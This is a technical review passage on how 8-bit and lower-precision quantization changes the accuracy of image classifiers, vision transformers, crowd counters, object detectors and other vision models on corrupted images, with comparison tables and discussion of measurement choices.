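An engineer can't tell from an average over ImageNet-C whether to worry most about fog, noise or a badly focused lens. Studies that break their results down by type often name a most harmful corruption, which can mean either the one on which a quantized network scores lowest or the one on which it falls furthest below its full-precision original. If F(c) and Q(c) are the accuracies of the full-precision and quantized networks on corruption c, the first is the corruption with the smallest Q(c), and the second is the one with the largest F(c) − Q(c). Q(c) can be very low simply because F(c) is low too.

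### The lowest scores

Xiao and colleagues rank corruptions by how far accuracy falls below a network's own clean accuracy. In their tests of QAT networks, noise reduced accuracy the most, followed by blur, weather (apart from brightness) and the digital corruptions. Impulse noise, which turns scattered colour values fully on or off, was the worst single corruption for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and RegNetX-600M, while frosted-glass blur was the worst for MobileNetV2. Brightness was the mildest for all four networks.

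The corruptions rank in the same order of difficulty for full-precision ResNet-18. Its accuracy averages 23.2 percent on the three kinds of noise, compared with 16.8 percent for the 2-bit LSQ version. The corresponding figures are 27.6 and 21.9 percent on blur, 31.2 and 24.5 on weather excluding brightness, and 39.5 and 32.7 on the digital group. The order therefore reflects how hard ImageNet-C's corruptions are for this network at any precision.

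Impulse noise greatly reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 with or without quantization. The eleven quantized versions lost an average of 76.3 percent of their clean accuracy, or 74.8 percent without the two 2-bit versions, while the full-precision network lost 72.2 percent. Changes in brightness caused much smaller losses, averaging 16.3 percent for the quantized networks and 15.5 percent for the full-precision network.

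Xiao and colleagues' short forerunner to *RobustMQ* reports average decreases of about 50 percent for impulse noise and 10 percent for brightness. These appear to be losses in percentage points, which would explain why they differ from the 76 and 16 percent figures. The quantized ResNet-18 networks lost an average of 53 points under impulse noise and 11 under brightness, compared with 51 and 11 points for the full-precision network.

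The quantized MobileNetV2 networks lost an average of 73 percent of their clean accuracy under glass blur. *RobustMQ* tabulates accuracy by corruption only for ResNet-18, so its tables do not show how much of that loss quantization added.

### The largest added losses

The next table compares full-precision ResNet-18 with its 8-bit and 2-bit LSQ versions. Accuracies are averages over the five severities. Each loss appears in percentage points and, in brackets, as a share of the full-precision accuracy on the same images. A negative loss means the quantized model was more accurate.

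| Images | Full precision | 8 bits | 2 bits | Loss at 8 bits | Loss at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 39.59% | 37.29% | 30.59% | 2.30 (5.8%) | 9.00 (22.7%) |
| Contrast | 34.32% | 31.72% | 25.92% | 2.60 (7.6%) | 8.40 (24.5%) |
| Fog | 36.78% | 34.86% | 28.54% | 1.92 (5.2%) | 8.24 (22.4%) |
| Defocus blur | 28.34% | 25.91% | 20.79% | 2.43 (8.6%) | 7.55 (26.6%) |
| Impulse noise | 19.76% | 18.34% | 12.70% | 1.42 (7.2%) | 7.06 (35.7%) |
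| JPEG compression | 45.77% | 45.70% | 38.84% | 0.07 (0.2%) | 6.93 (15.1%) |
| Snow | 26.89% | 26.09% | 20.36% | 0.80 (3.0%) | 6.53 (24.3%) |
| Shot noise | 23.86% | 23.45% | 17.79% | 0.41 (1.7%) | 6.07 (25.4%) |
| Gaussian noise | 25.88% | 26.21% | 19.85% | −0.33 (−1.3%) | 6.03 (23.3%) |
| Brightness | 60.05% | 60.25% | 54.08% | −0.20 (−0.3%) | 5.97 (9.9%) |
| Zoom blur | 29.80% | 28.06% | 23.84% | 1.74 (5.8%) | 5.96 (20.0%) |
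| Motion blur | 30.37% | 28.91% | 24.45% | 1.46 (4.8%) | 5.92 (19.5%) |
| Frost | 29.96% | 29.74% | 24.49% | 0.22 (0.7%) | 5.47 (18.3%) |
| Glass blur | 21.88% | 21.03% | 18.62% | 0.85 (3.9%) | 3.26 (14.9%) |
| Elastic transformation | 38.50% | 37.92% | 35.49% | 0.58 (1.5%) | 3.01 (7.8%) |
| None (clean) | 71.06% | 71.31% | 65.97% | −0.25 (−0.4%) | 5.09 (7.2%) |

At 8 bits, scores drop the most points on contrast, defocus blur, pixelation and fog, and do not drop on Gaussian noise or brightness. The noise corruptions as a group have the lowest scores but lose only 0.5 points on average, compared with 1.6 for blur and 1.4 for the digital group. At 2 bits, scores drop the most points on pixelation, contrast and fog.

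Xiao and colleagues list glass blur among the corruptions most harmful to quantized models, but it is also the second-hardest corruption for the full-precision network, after impulse noise. When quantized to 2 bits, the network loses 3.26 points on glass blur and 5.09 on clean images, so the excess loss for glass blur is negative.

The other QAT methods provide a partial check. The table lists the added losses for ResNet-18, in points, in the order DoReFa, PACT, LSQ. The 2-bit column omits PACT because it failed to converge.

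| Images | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.95 / 0.84 / 2.60 | 3.19 / 4.69 / 3.67 | 11.21 / 8.40 |
| Defocus blur | 2.38 / 2.27 / 2.43 | 3.66 / 4.38 / 3.33 | 11.06 / 7.55 |
| Pixelation | 1.88 / 1.97 / 2.30 | 3.26 / 3.76 / 3.60 | 12.14 / 9.00 |
| Fog | 1.21 / 1.24 / 1.92 | 2.87 / 3.45 / 3.00 | 11.53 / 8.24 |
| Impulse noise | 1.88 / 1.81 / 1.42 | 2.82 / 2.66 / 2.22 | 10.50 / 7.06 |
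| Gaussian noise | 0.20 / 0.32 / −0.33 | 0.65 / 1.00 / 0.09 | 10.50 / 6.03 |
| None (clean) | −0.45 / −0.37 / −0.25 | 0.46 / 0.65 / 0.54 | 8.75 / 5.09 |

Contrast, defocus blur, pixelation and fog cause the four largest losses in points in all five networks at 4 or 2 bits. At 8 bits, the three methods agree closely on defocus blur, fairly closely on pixelation, and less well on fog and contrast. Only LSQ has a large contrast loss at 8 bits, so that loss is not a general effect of 8-bit arithmetic.

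Comparing a low-bit network with its own 8-bit version removes much of the influence of retraining. With DoReFa and PACT, going from 8 to 4 bits lowers accuracy more on contrast than on any other corruption (by 2.24 and 3.85 points), while clean accuracy falls by only about one point. With LSQ, the same change lowers accuracy by 1.07 points on contrast and 0.79 on clean images. Going from 8 to 2 bits with LSQ lowers accuracy most on JPEG compression (6.86 points) and pixelation (6.70), and only slightly more on contrast (5.80) than on clean images (5.34). In ResNet-18, coarser rounding seems to reduce accuracy more on low-contrast images than on clean ones, but how much more depends on the quantizer.

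### Points or proportions

Corruptions rank differently by percentage points lost than by share of accuracy lost, because accuracy before quantization differs between them. At 2 bits, quantization lowers accuracy on pixelated images by 9.00 points from 39.59, a 23 percent loss. It lowers accuracy under impulse noise by only 7.06 points, but from 19.76, a 36 percent loss. By share, impulse noise is clearly the worst corruption at 2 bits, followed by defocus blur, and at 8 bits defocus blur overtakes contrast. Ranking by excess loss, which subtracts the loss on clean images, doesn't change the order by points because the same number is subtracted for every corruption.

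The 2-bit network makes 900 more mistakes than the original on 10,000 pixelated pictures, and 706 more on 10,000 pictures with impulse noise. Percentage points are therefore the suitable measure for an engineer counting extra mistakes.

The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) offer a compromise, since they depend less on the starting accuracy. At 2 bits, the odds fall by 21 percent on clean images and 41 percent under impulse noise. The next largest falls are for the four corruptions that lose the most accuracy points: defocus blur (34 percent), contrast and pixelation (33 percent each), and fog (31 percent). The odds fall about as much under brightness changes as on clean images, and still fall less under glass blur and elastic transformation.

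### A different pattern in transformers

ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, has a different pattern of losses. An appendix to *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) lists the accuracy of PTQ versions on each corruption at severity 5 but gives only an average for full precision, so the full-precision breakdown below comes from *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (2024), for the same architecture. The full-precision averages are close, at 55.5 percent in the 2024 paper and 55.6 percent in the 2026 one, but small differences between the first two columns mean little. The clean row comes entirely from the 2026 paper.

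| Images | Full precision | W8A8 | W6A6 | W4A4 | W3A3 | Loss at W3A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 57.5% | 56.4% | 44.5% | 45.0% | 13.8% | 43.7 (76%) |
| Shot noise | 56.8% | 56.0% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 13.4% | 43.4 (76%) |
| Gaussian noise | 56.8% | 56.3% | 44.2% | 45.3% | 14.5% | 42.3 (74%) |
| Snow | 62.2% | 61.1% | 53.6% | 49.1% | 25.6% | 36.6 (59%) |
| Pixelation | 67.0% | 65.7% | 59.9% | 56.1% | 35.3% | 31.7 (47%) |
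| Fog | 65.7% | 67.3% | 56.2% | 60.9% | 37.8% | 27.9 (42%) |
| Contrast | 32.6% | 25.8% | 26.7% | 21.6% | 4.8% | 27.8 (85%) |
| Frost | 62.5% | 62.2% | 60.4% | 57.1% | 35.3% | 27.2 (44%) |
| Motion blur | 53.1% | 52.4% | 43.1% | 44.0% | 27.2% | 25.9 (49%) |
| Defocus blur | 46.9% | 46.6% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 27.4% | 19.5 (42%) |
| Elastic transformation | 46.0% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 38.5% | 28.9% | 17.1 (37%) |
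| Glass blur | 35.6% | 34.3% | 30.6% | 29.5% | 18.6% | 17.0 (48%) |
| Zoom blur | 44.8% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 37.2% | 27.9% | 16.9 (38%) |
| JPEG compression | 67.6% | 66.7% | 64.5% | 63.7% | 51.0% | 16.6 (25%) |
| Brightness | 77.7% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 63.8% | 13.9 (18%) |
| None (clean) | 84.3% | 84.1% | 82.7% | 82.9% | 76.8% | 7.5 (9%) |

The 2024 paper also tested 8-bit and 6-bit versions. The 8-bit network scored 24.6 percent on contrast, 8 points below full precision, but lost an average of only 0.9 points on the other 14 corruptions. It gained a point on fog. The 6-bit network lost the most on the three kinds of noise, between 12.6 and 14.8 points, and lost 5.2 points on contrast.

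The full-precision transformer scores slightly above its overall average on all three kinds of noise, but at 3 bits its accuracy on noise is about half its average. Contrast is its hardest corruption at both precisions. Quantizing the transformer to 3 bits lowers accuracy on noise by the most percentage points but removes the largest share of full-precision accuracy on contrast, the reverse of the pattern for ResNet-18.

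Part of the pattern depends on the quantizer. The 8-bit and 6-bit networks use PTQ4ViT, and the 4-bit and 3-bit networks use AdaLog, which spaces some activation values logarithmically. At 6 bits, average accuracy over all corruptions is 54.8 percent with AdaLog and only 47.7 percent with PTQ4ViT, so 6-bit arithmetic alone does not explain the large noise losses in the W6A6 column. Between 4 and 3 bits, both with AdaLog, accuracy falls by about 31 points on each kind of noise, 17 on contrast and 6 on clean images. This is good evidence that coarser quantization especially harms this transformer's accuracy on noisy images. In *Recti-Q*'s tests of DeiT-S with 4-bit weights, contrast and the three kinds of noise were also the most damaging corruptions.

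Quantization also lowers accuracy more on corruptions outside the standard 15 than on clean images. Going from 8 to 3 bits lowers ViT-B's accuracy by 7 points on clean images, but by an average of 26 on ImageNet-C's 15 standard corruptions and 27 on its four extra ones. Accuracy also falls by 27 points on ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten synthetic corruptions chosen to look unlike the standard ones, and by 18 on ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions take account of the scene's three-dimensional shape.

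The type of image matters as well. Pixelation is one of the milder standard corruptions for the 3-bit transformer on ImageNet-C. But a 3-bit version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored 44.7 percent on pixelated pictures, compared with an average of 76.3 percent across all 15 corruptions. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that pixelation may remove more of what identifies the object.

### Why low contrast might be a problem

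No study described here isolates why quantized models lose so much accuracy on low-contrast images, so the explanations that follow are conjectures. Contrast reduction, fog, defocus blur and pixelation all weaken differences between parts of an image. If the activations then vary less while the quantizer's steps stay the same size, fewer levels separate one pattern from another.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because contrast also suffered most in *Recti-Q*, where only the weights were quantized. Rounded weights could cause trouble in another way. Write the input to the first layer as m + k·d, where m is the picture's average colour, d is its pattern of light and dark, and k is the share of the contrast that remains. With rounding errors ΔW in the weights, the layer computes

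(W + ΔW)(m + k·d) = W·m + k·W·d + ΔW·m + k·ΔW·d

Lowering the contrast shrinks the useful pattern, k·W·d, but not the error ΔW·m. If k is 0.25, this part of the error is four times as large relative to the pattern as in the original picture. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, because later layers are not linear. A study would have to measure the errors layer by layer to show whether they explain the loss of accuracy.

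Some results fit neither explanation well. Glass blur also removes detail, yet it has one of the smallest added losses in ResNet-18. In both ViT-B studies, the 8-bit network scored slightly lower on contrast than the 6-bit one, even though coarser rounding should reduce accuracy. The two studies used the same quantization method, so a quirk in how it sets scales could have affected both.

NEO, a correction method, keeps a running average of the features that enter the final layer and uses it to recentre them. In the 2026 paper's tests of ViT-B, this raised 8-bit accuracy on low-contrast images from 25.8 to 57.1 percent, but 3-bit accuracy only from 4.8 to 8.0 percent. Much of the information needed to classify these images evidently survives 8-bit quantization, although the features have shifted. At 3 bits, a simple shift explains little of the failure. Full-precision networks have the problem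 too. A different correction method, proposed in the 2024 paper, raised full-precision accuracy on low-contrast images from 32.6 to 67.7 percent.

### Severity and uncertainty

The ResNet-18 breakdown averages all five severities, while the ViT-B results use only the highest, so some of the difference between their patterns may come from severity rather than architecture. In *Recti-Q*, DeiT-S loses less accuracy from 4-bit weights at lower severities. But losses cannot keep growing as accuracy nears zero, and the 3-bit ViT-B scores only 4.8 percent on severe contrast reduction. Quantization could lower its accuracy by at most 32.6 points on contrast, compared with up to 57 on noise, so the table, which lists losses in percentage points, probably understates the harm to low-contrast images.

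The breakdowns also lack useful error bars. Xiao and colleagues give one result for each network. Among the ResNet-50 networks discussed earlier, changing only the random seed made accuracy on severe pixelation vary by several points, so an 8-bit loss of about 2 points on pixelation is weak evidence on its own. All three QAT methods show similar losses on pixelation, which strengthens the evidence, but they started from the same checkpoint, and the similarity could come from that.

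Each ViT-B accuracy in the 2026 breakdown comes from 5,000 pictures, so a score near 50 percent has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. Comparing two networks on the same pictures usually reduces the uncertainty in their difference. The paper's main tests used three seeds, but these changed only the order of the images and the random choices of some correction methods, not the quantized network or its calibration images. The large losses on noise at 3 bits are far beyond sampling error, but differences of a point or less at 8 bits are too small to rank corruptions reliably.

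### Slowly changing frames

The ranking differs again on the ImageNet-P sequences. This table shows how often ResNet-18's predictions changed at full precision and with LSQ. The final column divides the 2-bit rate by the full-precision rate.

| Sequence | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 4.9% | 7.0% | 14.0% | 27.7% | 5.7 |
| Brightness | 3.9% | 5.9% | 10.2% | 20.2% | 5.2 |
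| Tilt | 5.0% | 6.1% | 9.9% | 19.6% | 3.9 |
| Motion blur | 7.6% | 9.2% | 14.8% | 27.5% | 3.6 |
| Snow | 9.1% | 10.2% | 15.9% | 29.5% | 3.2 |
| Translation | 6.8% | 7.6% | 10.4% | 18.8% | 2.8 |
| Rotation | 9.0% | 9.7% | 12.6% | 21.8% | 2.4 |
| Scale | 14.5% | 14.7% | 17.0% | 25.9% | 1.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.4% | 16.0% | 17.5% | 25.4% | 1.5 |
| Shot noise | 20.7% | 20.0% | 21.2% | 29.1% | 1.4 |

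Xiao and colleagues conclude that shot noise affects all models most severely and brightness least. That holds for the full-precision and 8-bit networks here, but at 4 bits, predictions change slightly less often under tilt than under brightness. At 2 bits, they change most often in the snow sequences and least often under translation, where the picture slides sideways.

The corruptions rank differently by how much instability quantization adds. Instability increases most for zoom blur, both in points and as a ratio, and least for the two kinds of noise. At 8 bits, predictions on the noise sequences are slightly more stable than at full precision. Xiao and colleagues note a similar exception for RegNetX-600M under shot noise.

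The way the benchmark counts flips probably contributes to this. In most sequences it compares neighbouring frames, which are almost identical, so a full-precision network rarely changes its answer. In noise sequences it compares each frame with a clean first frame, which produces many flips even at full precision. A 2-bit network flips often in every sequence, at rates of 18.8 to 29.5 percent, compared with 3.9 to 20.7 percent at full precision. It may do so because tiny changes in a picture push activations across the boundary between two widely spaced values.

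Under changed brightness, the 4-bit LSQ network is only 0.65 points less accurate than the full-precision original, about the same loss as on clean images, but its predictions change 2.6 times as often from one frame to the next. Measuring only accuracy would not reveal this instability in a camera used in changing daylight.

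## Object detection, crowd counting and other visual tasks

Vision systems on streets, cars and phones are often used to find objects, count people or track a hand, not just to give each image a single label. Errors in these tasks vary in degree, since a detector can find a car but misplace its box, and a crowd counter can be off by two people or two hundred. Two recent studies tested 8-bit PTQ on such tasks with corrupted images. In both, the 8-bit models varied widely, and a few did far worse than the rest.

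### Crowd counting with a 16-bit control

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models on 2,432 photographs from four collections. They applied 23 corruptions at three severities, covering weather, optics and motion, sensor and exposure faults, compression and transmission, distracting clutter, and loss of visibility. Seven of the corruptions can hide people, for example by cropping the picture or placing a railing in front of the crowd. For those seven, they corrected the true count and scaled the error to the share of heads still visible.

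Every model was compiled with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for preparing networks to run on its chips, in 32-bit floating point (FP32), 16-bit floating point (FP16) and 8-bit integers (INT8). The INT8 versions use post-training quantization (PTQ), with activation ranges calibrated on clean training photographs, and keep some operations at higher precision.

The basic score is the mean absolute error, the average number of people by which a model miscounts. For precision p, let E(p) be this error on clean images and M(p) its average over all corruptions and severities. The relative degradation is

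RD(p) = 100 · [M(p) − E(p)] / E(p)

A model whose count is off by 10 people on clean images and 15 on corrupted ones has a relative degradation (RD) of 50 percent. The difference RD(INT8) − RD(FP32) measures how much quantization changes this degradation.

The FP16 version is a control, like the 16-bit networks in Hooker and colleagues' study. It goes through the same compiler as the INT8 version, so its difference from FP32 shows how much the score changes without coarse quantization. An INT8 change no larger than that would be weak evidence that coarse quantization affected the score.

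Converting these models to INT8 alters how they respond to corruption, usually more than converting them to FP16 does. Across the 104 pairs of model and collection, the median size of the change in relative degradation was 1.91 percentage points for INT8 and 0.04 for FP16. The FP16 change was within 0.39 points in 95 percent of pairs, and the INT8 change exceeded that limit in 91 pairs.

However, quantization does not change robustness in a consistent direction. Relative degradation fell in 60 pairs and rose in 44, a split that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Excess loss, defined here as the change in corrupted error minus the change in clean error, also shows no consistent direction. Calculated from the published errors, rounded to a tenth of a person, it is positive in 42 pairs, negative in 56 and zero in six.

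The largest changes need a closer look, because relative degradation divides by the clean error of the same version. These are some of the extreme cases, with errors in people:

| Model and collection | Clean error, FP32 → INT8 | Corrupted error, FP32 → INT8 | Relative degradation, FP32 → INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCNN, ShanghaiTech B | 18.3 → 18.2 | 41.9 → 52.4 | 129.3% → 187.4% |
| ZIP-Pico, ShanghaiTech B | 9.7 → 9.8 | 19.7 → 23.4 | 102.7% → 139.9% |
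| ZIP-Nano, ShanghaiTech A | 70.5 → 62.3 | 86.1 → 82.9 | 22.1% → 33.0% |
| GCHF, ShanghaiTech B | 7.1 → 8.3 | 14.2 → 14.6 | 100.2% → 76.8% |
| ZIP-Pico, JHU-Crowd++ | 76.0 → 91.4 | 85.0 → 95.8 | 11.9% → 4.8% |

The first two rows show real failures under corruption that a test on clean images would have missed. In the other three, relative degradation is misleading. ZIP-Nano looks less robust at INT8, although it counted better on both clean and corrupted images. GCHF and the JHU-Crowd++ version of ZIP-Pico look more robust, although both counted worse on clean and corrupted images. Across all 104 pairs, relative degradation fell more often than it rose, but the error on corrupted images rose in 59 pairs and fell in 43.

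MCNN's failure seems to come mostly from one corruption, cropping the field of view. On ShanghaiTech B, cropping raised the average model's error by 49 percent at FP32 and 117 percent at INT8. MCNN probably accounts for most of that jump, because under cropping it had the largest change of any model and nine-tenths of all changes were below 9 points. Cropping adds no noise or blur, so the cause may be a fault in this particular 8-bit version, perhaps in how it handles images of an unusual shape, rather than a general sensitivity to poor images.

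Relative changes also look larger on ShanghaiTech B because its clean errors are small, with a median of about 8 people compared with 63 on ShanghaiTech A. Even the FP16 control differed from FP32 there in one case, with the relative degradation of FIDTM, a model that locates individual heads, falling from 121.8 percent at FP32 to 99.0 percent at FP16.

Far-field defocus, which blurs the distant part of a crowd, was the hardest corruption at full precision, nearly doubling the average error. It also produced the largest INT8 changes, with a median absolute change of 6.0 points, followed by Gaussian noise at 5.9 and haze at 3.9. But the changes went in both directions, so the median signed changes were only −1.1 points for defocus, +0.6 for noise and −0.9 for haze. Fog and defocus blur were among the corruptions that hurt the quantized ResNet-18 most, but that pattern does not recur here.

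Anyone choosing a counting model has reason to test the exact version they will run, because on two of the four datasets the model with the lowest error on corrupted images at FP32 was no longer the best at INT8. INT8 was also slower than FP16 in 17 of 104 measurements on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for use near cameras. Hasan and Peng measured speed on the Jetson but accuracy on a data-centre chip, so they did not test the Jetson's own counts on corrupted images.

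### Detectors, and calibration on bad pictures

The crowd-counting tests used only clean calibration images. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) tried including corrupted images as well. The study used five sizes of YOLO12, a fast object detector, and COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. One static INT8 version of each detector was calibrated on 1,000 clean images, and the other on 1,000 images, half of them degraded.

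Scores are mean average precision (mAP) out of 100, which measures how well a detector finds objects, names them correctly and draws tight boxes around them. The study reports each model's clean score and the percentage of it lost under degradation, which together give the absolute loss. The next table shows how many points lower each model scored in INT8, calibrated on clean images, than in FP32.

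| Model size | Clean mAP, FP32 → INT8 | Loss, clean | Loss, low noise | Loss, medium noise | Loss, medium blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 → 33.3 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Small | 47.6 → 41.1 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Medium | 52.3 → 48.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Large | 53.5 → 50.8 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Extra-large | 55.1 → 52.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

Karimov and colleagues conclude that static INT8 models are consistently more sensitive to noise than FP32 models, because they lose a larger percentage of their own clean score at every size. The pattern is less consistent when the loss is measured in points. Low noise widens the gap between FP32 and INT8 at four of the five sizes, by up to 2.9 points, but medium noise widens it at only two. Under medium noise, even the FP32 version of the smallest detector scores only about 16, which leaves little room for quantization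 to lower the score further. Under blur, the gap is smaller than on clean images at four of the five sizes.

The noise was moderate, with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.12 for low noise and 0.14 to 0.22 for medium on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 at the top severity of ImageNet-C. Lower contrast and heavy JPEG compression generally lowered the detectors' scores by less than 2 percent at any precision, so these settings were probably too mild to reveal a problem like the one quantized classifiers have with low contrast.

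Calibrating on degraded images made almost no difference to the nano and small models. The extra-large model seemed to benefit most, since its relative drop under medium noise shrank from 34.7 to 28.1 percent. But its clean score also fell, which makes any relative drop look better. The absolute scores show how much it gained:

| Test images, extra-large model | FP32 | INT8, clean calibration | INT8, mixed calibration |
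|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.1 | 52.0 | 50.3 |
| Low noise | 49.0 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Medium noise | 40.1 | 34.0 | 36.2 |
| Medium blur | 48.6 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| Half of the images degraded | 52.8 | 48.0 | 48.0 |

Mixed calibration gained 2.2 points under medium noise but nothing in the other degraded tests, and it lost 1.7 points on clean images. At other model sizes, the only large effects were under low noise, where the large model gained about 2.8 points and the medium one lost about 2.3. In every other test, the relative drop for those two models changed by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. Two isolated changes in opposite directions look more like chance than a benefit of calibration. An engineer who runs the largest model and expects steady, fairly strong noise might try mixed calibration, but should also check the score on clean images.

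The study also includes a dynamic 8-bit version, made with ONNX Runtime. Its clean scores matched FP32 to four decimal places at all five sizes, and its relative drops were identical. Such a close match would be surprising with 8-bit arithmetic, since even FP16 changed most of the scores slightly. The conversion may have left most of the calculation unquantized, so the match is weak evidence that dynamic quantization is harmless. FP16 was the best choice on the graphics card in these tests, because it lost at most 0.04 points of clean mAP and ran faster than static INT8 at every size.

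*Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Cygert and Czyżewski, 2021) also found that noise did the most damage, but it studied pruning and left quantization for later work. It tested pruned versions of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded mostly by day and in good weather. Without special training, every version scored zero under noise, so the effect of pruning there could not be measured. In versions trained with noise, blur and colour changes, removing 70 percent of the filters lowered mAP by 4.3 points on clean images, 9.1 under noise (from 19.4 to 10.3) and only 1.3 under blur (from 12.6 to 11.3).

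Cygert and Czyżewski's tests on real night-time photographs are a useful model for studies of quantization. When they pruned 70 percent of the filters, detectors trained on daytime pictures from another collection, EuroCity Persons, lost 3.7 points by day and 5.2 by night. With the augmented training, the detectors lost 3.8 points both by day and by night. These results apply only to pruning and cannot be used to predict the effect of 8-bit weights at night.

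### Three blurred pictures

Larger vision-language models need compression to fit on small devices. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on 100 images before and after moderate Gaussian blur. The 4-bit version stored only its weights in 4 bits, using the NF4 format.

| Model | Clean | Blurred | Loss |
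|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, 4-bit | 100% | 97% | 3 points |
| Qwen 7B, 16-bit | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Qwen 3B, 16-bit | 81% | 77% | 4 points |
| SmolVLM2-500M, 16-bit | 100% | 97% | 3 points |

Erol takes the first two rows as a sign that quantization makes the model more sensitive to blur, but notes that 100 pictures can only suggest a direction. They are weak evidence even for that, because the test used pictures that the 4-bit Qwen and SmolVLM2 had both answered correctly. This guaranteed the 4-bit model a clean score of 100 percent, so it could only get worse. The 16-bit Qwen started with three mistakes, so under blur it could correct old mistakes as well as make new ones. The two versions scored the same on the blurred pictures. The whole difference in how much their scores fell comes from the clean scores, which depended on how the pictures were selected.

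The sample would be too small even without this problem. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 4-bit model's loss runs from 0 to 7 points. Even in the most favourable case, where precision made a difference on exactly three pictures and the 16-bit model did better on all three, chance alone would make all three favour the same model a quarter of the time. Passing the usual 5 percent threshold would take at least six such differences, all in the same direction. At three per hundred pictures, that would require about 200 pictures. A fair test would also choose the pictures without looking at either model's answers.

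### Training a low-bit network on the device

*Sensitivity-Gated Accumulator Caching for On-Device Learning of Low-Bit Hand Networks* (Ghandali, Mamgain and colleagues, 2026) tested a 383,000-parameter network that locates 21 points on a hand. The quantized version stored most weights in 4 bits and those of the first and last layers in 8 bits. The score is the percentage of points placed within a fifth of the image's width of their true position. On 1,000 hands, quantization changed the score from 67.9 to 68.0 percent on clean images. It lowered the score from 55.8 to 54.5 percent for a simulated dark, noisy webcam, and from 44.5 to 43.0 percent for a simulated bright, low-resolution webcam with motion blur.

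The excess losses of 1.4 and 1.6 points are in the same direction as the results for 4-bit weights in *Recti-Q*, though they come from one small network. The result on clean images depends heavily on the training run. A later version of the same network fell from 72.8 to 62.5 percent on clean images after the same kind of conversion.

A device could try to recover such losses by training further on pictures from its own camera, but ordinary rounding to 4 bits would erase the small weight change made at each step. In this network, neighbouring 4-bit values typically lie 0.011 apart, while one training step moves a weight by about 0.0003. QAT avoids this by storing a 32-bit copy and 64 bits of training records for each weight, which takes a lot of memory for a small device. Rounding up or down at random, with suitable probabilities, preserves the changes on average but adds noise at every step.

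The new method, SGAC, adds up small weight changes in 8-bit accumulators and alters a weight only when they total a whole quantization step. At any time, only about 23 percent of the weight groups have accumulators. These are the groups where rounding is likely to do the most harm, and the others get accumulators later.

Ghandali and colleagues ran their tests on FreiHAND-C, which applies 12 of the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 to pictures of hands. They trained with each method for 400 steps. All the adapted networks in their table ended up in the 4/8-bit format.

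| Version | Training memory per weight | Corrupted | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, no adaptation | – | 53.3% | 67.9% |
| Full-precision training, then conversion | 96 bits | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| QAT | 96 bits | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| Low-bit training with random rounding | 6.1 bits | 55.2% | 63.3% |
| SGAC | 8.1 bits | 57.4% | 67.0% |

A 4/8-bit network can therefore learn to handle corrupted images better than the full-precision network did before adaptation, using about a twelfth of the training memory that QAT needs. SGAC beats random rounding by 2.2 points on corrupted images, and this lead is fairly secure, with a 95 percent interval of 0.7 to 3.6 over three seeds. Its 0.8-point lead over full-precision training followed by conversion is not secure, because the interval includes zero.

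These scores do not measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, because the networks were trained and tested on the same 12 kinds. They also do not show how much low precision reduces performance under corruption, which would require the 4/8-bit network's score before adaptation or the score of an adapted full-precision network.

The tests on the simulated webcams show that a device can perform worse when it learns in one format and runs in another. One alternative, QLoRA, keeps the low-bit weights fixed and trains small full-precision adapters beside them. On the low-resolution webcam it reached 61.8 percent with separate adapters, but only 56.0 percent after they were merged into the 4/8-bit weights, because many of the changes were smaller than a rounding step. SGAC also reached 61.8 percent and needed no conversion afterwards. All these methods need labelled pictures, which in the hand-tracking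 system come from a two-minute guided session with the user.

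## Why the same rounding costs more on corrupted images

Going from full precision to 3 bits costs ViT-B, the transformer whose losses by corruption appear above, 7.5 points of accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 27.2 points on severely corrupted ones. The quantizer is the same in both cases, because PTQ fixes its scales before any test picture arrives. There are three main explanations for the difference:

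- Corruption pushes activations outside the calibrated range, so the quantizer clips more of them (overflow).
- Activations stay inside the range but bunch together, so the quantizer rounds values that used to be distinct to the same level (lost levels).
- The quantizer's errors stay the same size, but corruption has already narrowed the gap between the network's two highest class scores, so the same errors change more predictions (smaller margins).

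Cha, Kwon and Lee provide the most detailed evidence in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, where they propose a correction method, QuAR, and investigate why it works.

### How much the loss grows

The corrupted accuracies below are averages over the 15 standard corruptions at severity 5, on 5,000 pictures each. The last column is the quantized network's drop minus the full-precision network's drop.

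| Precision | Quantizer | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 84.3% | 55.58% | 28.7 | – |
| W8A8 | PTQ4ViT | 84.12% | 54.36% | 29.8 | 1.1 |
| W6A6 | PTQ4ViT | 82.74% | 47.68% | 35.1 | 6.4 |
| W4A4 | AdaLog | 82.88% | 47.30% | 35.6 | 6.9 |
| W3A3 | AdaLog | 76.76% | 28.35% | 48.4 | 19.7 |

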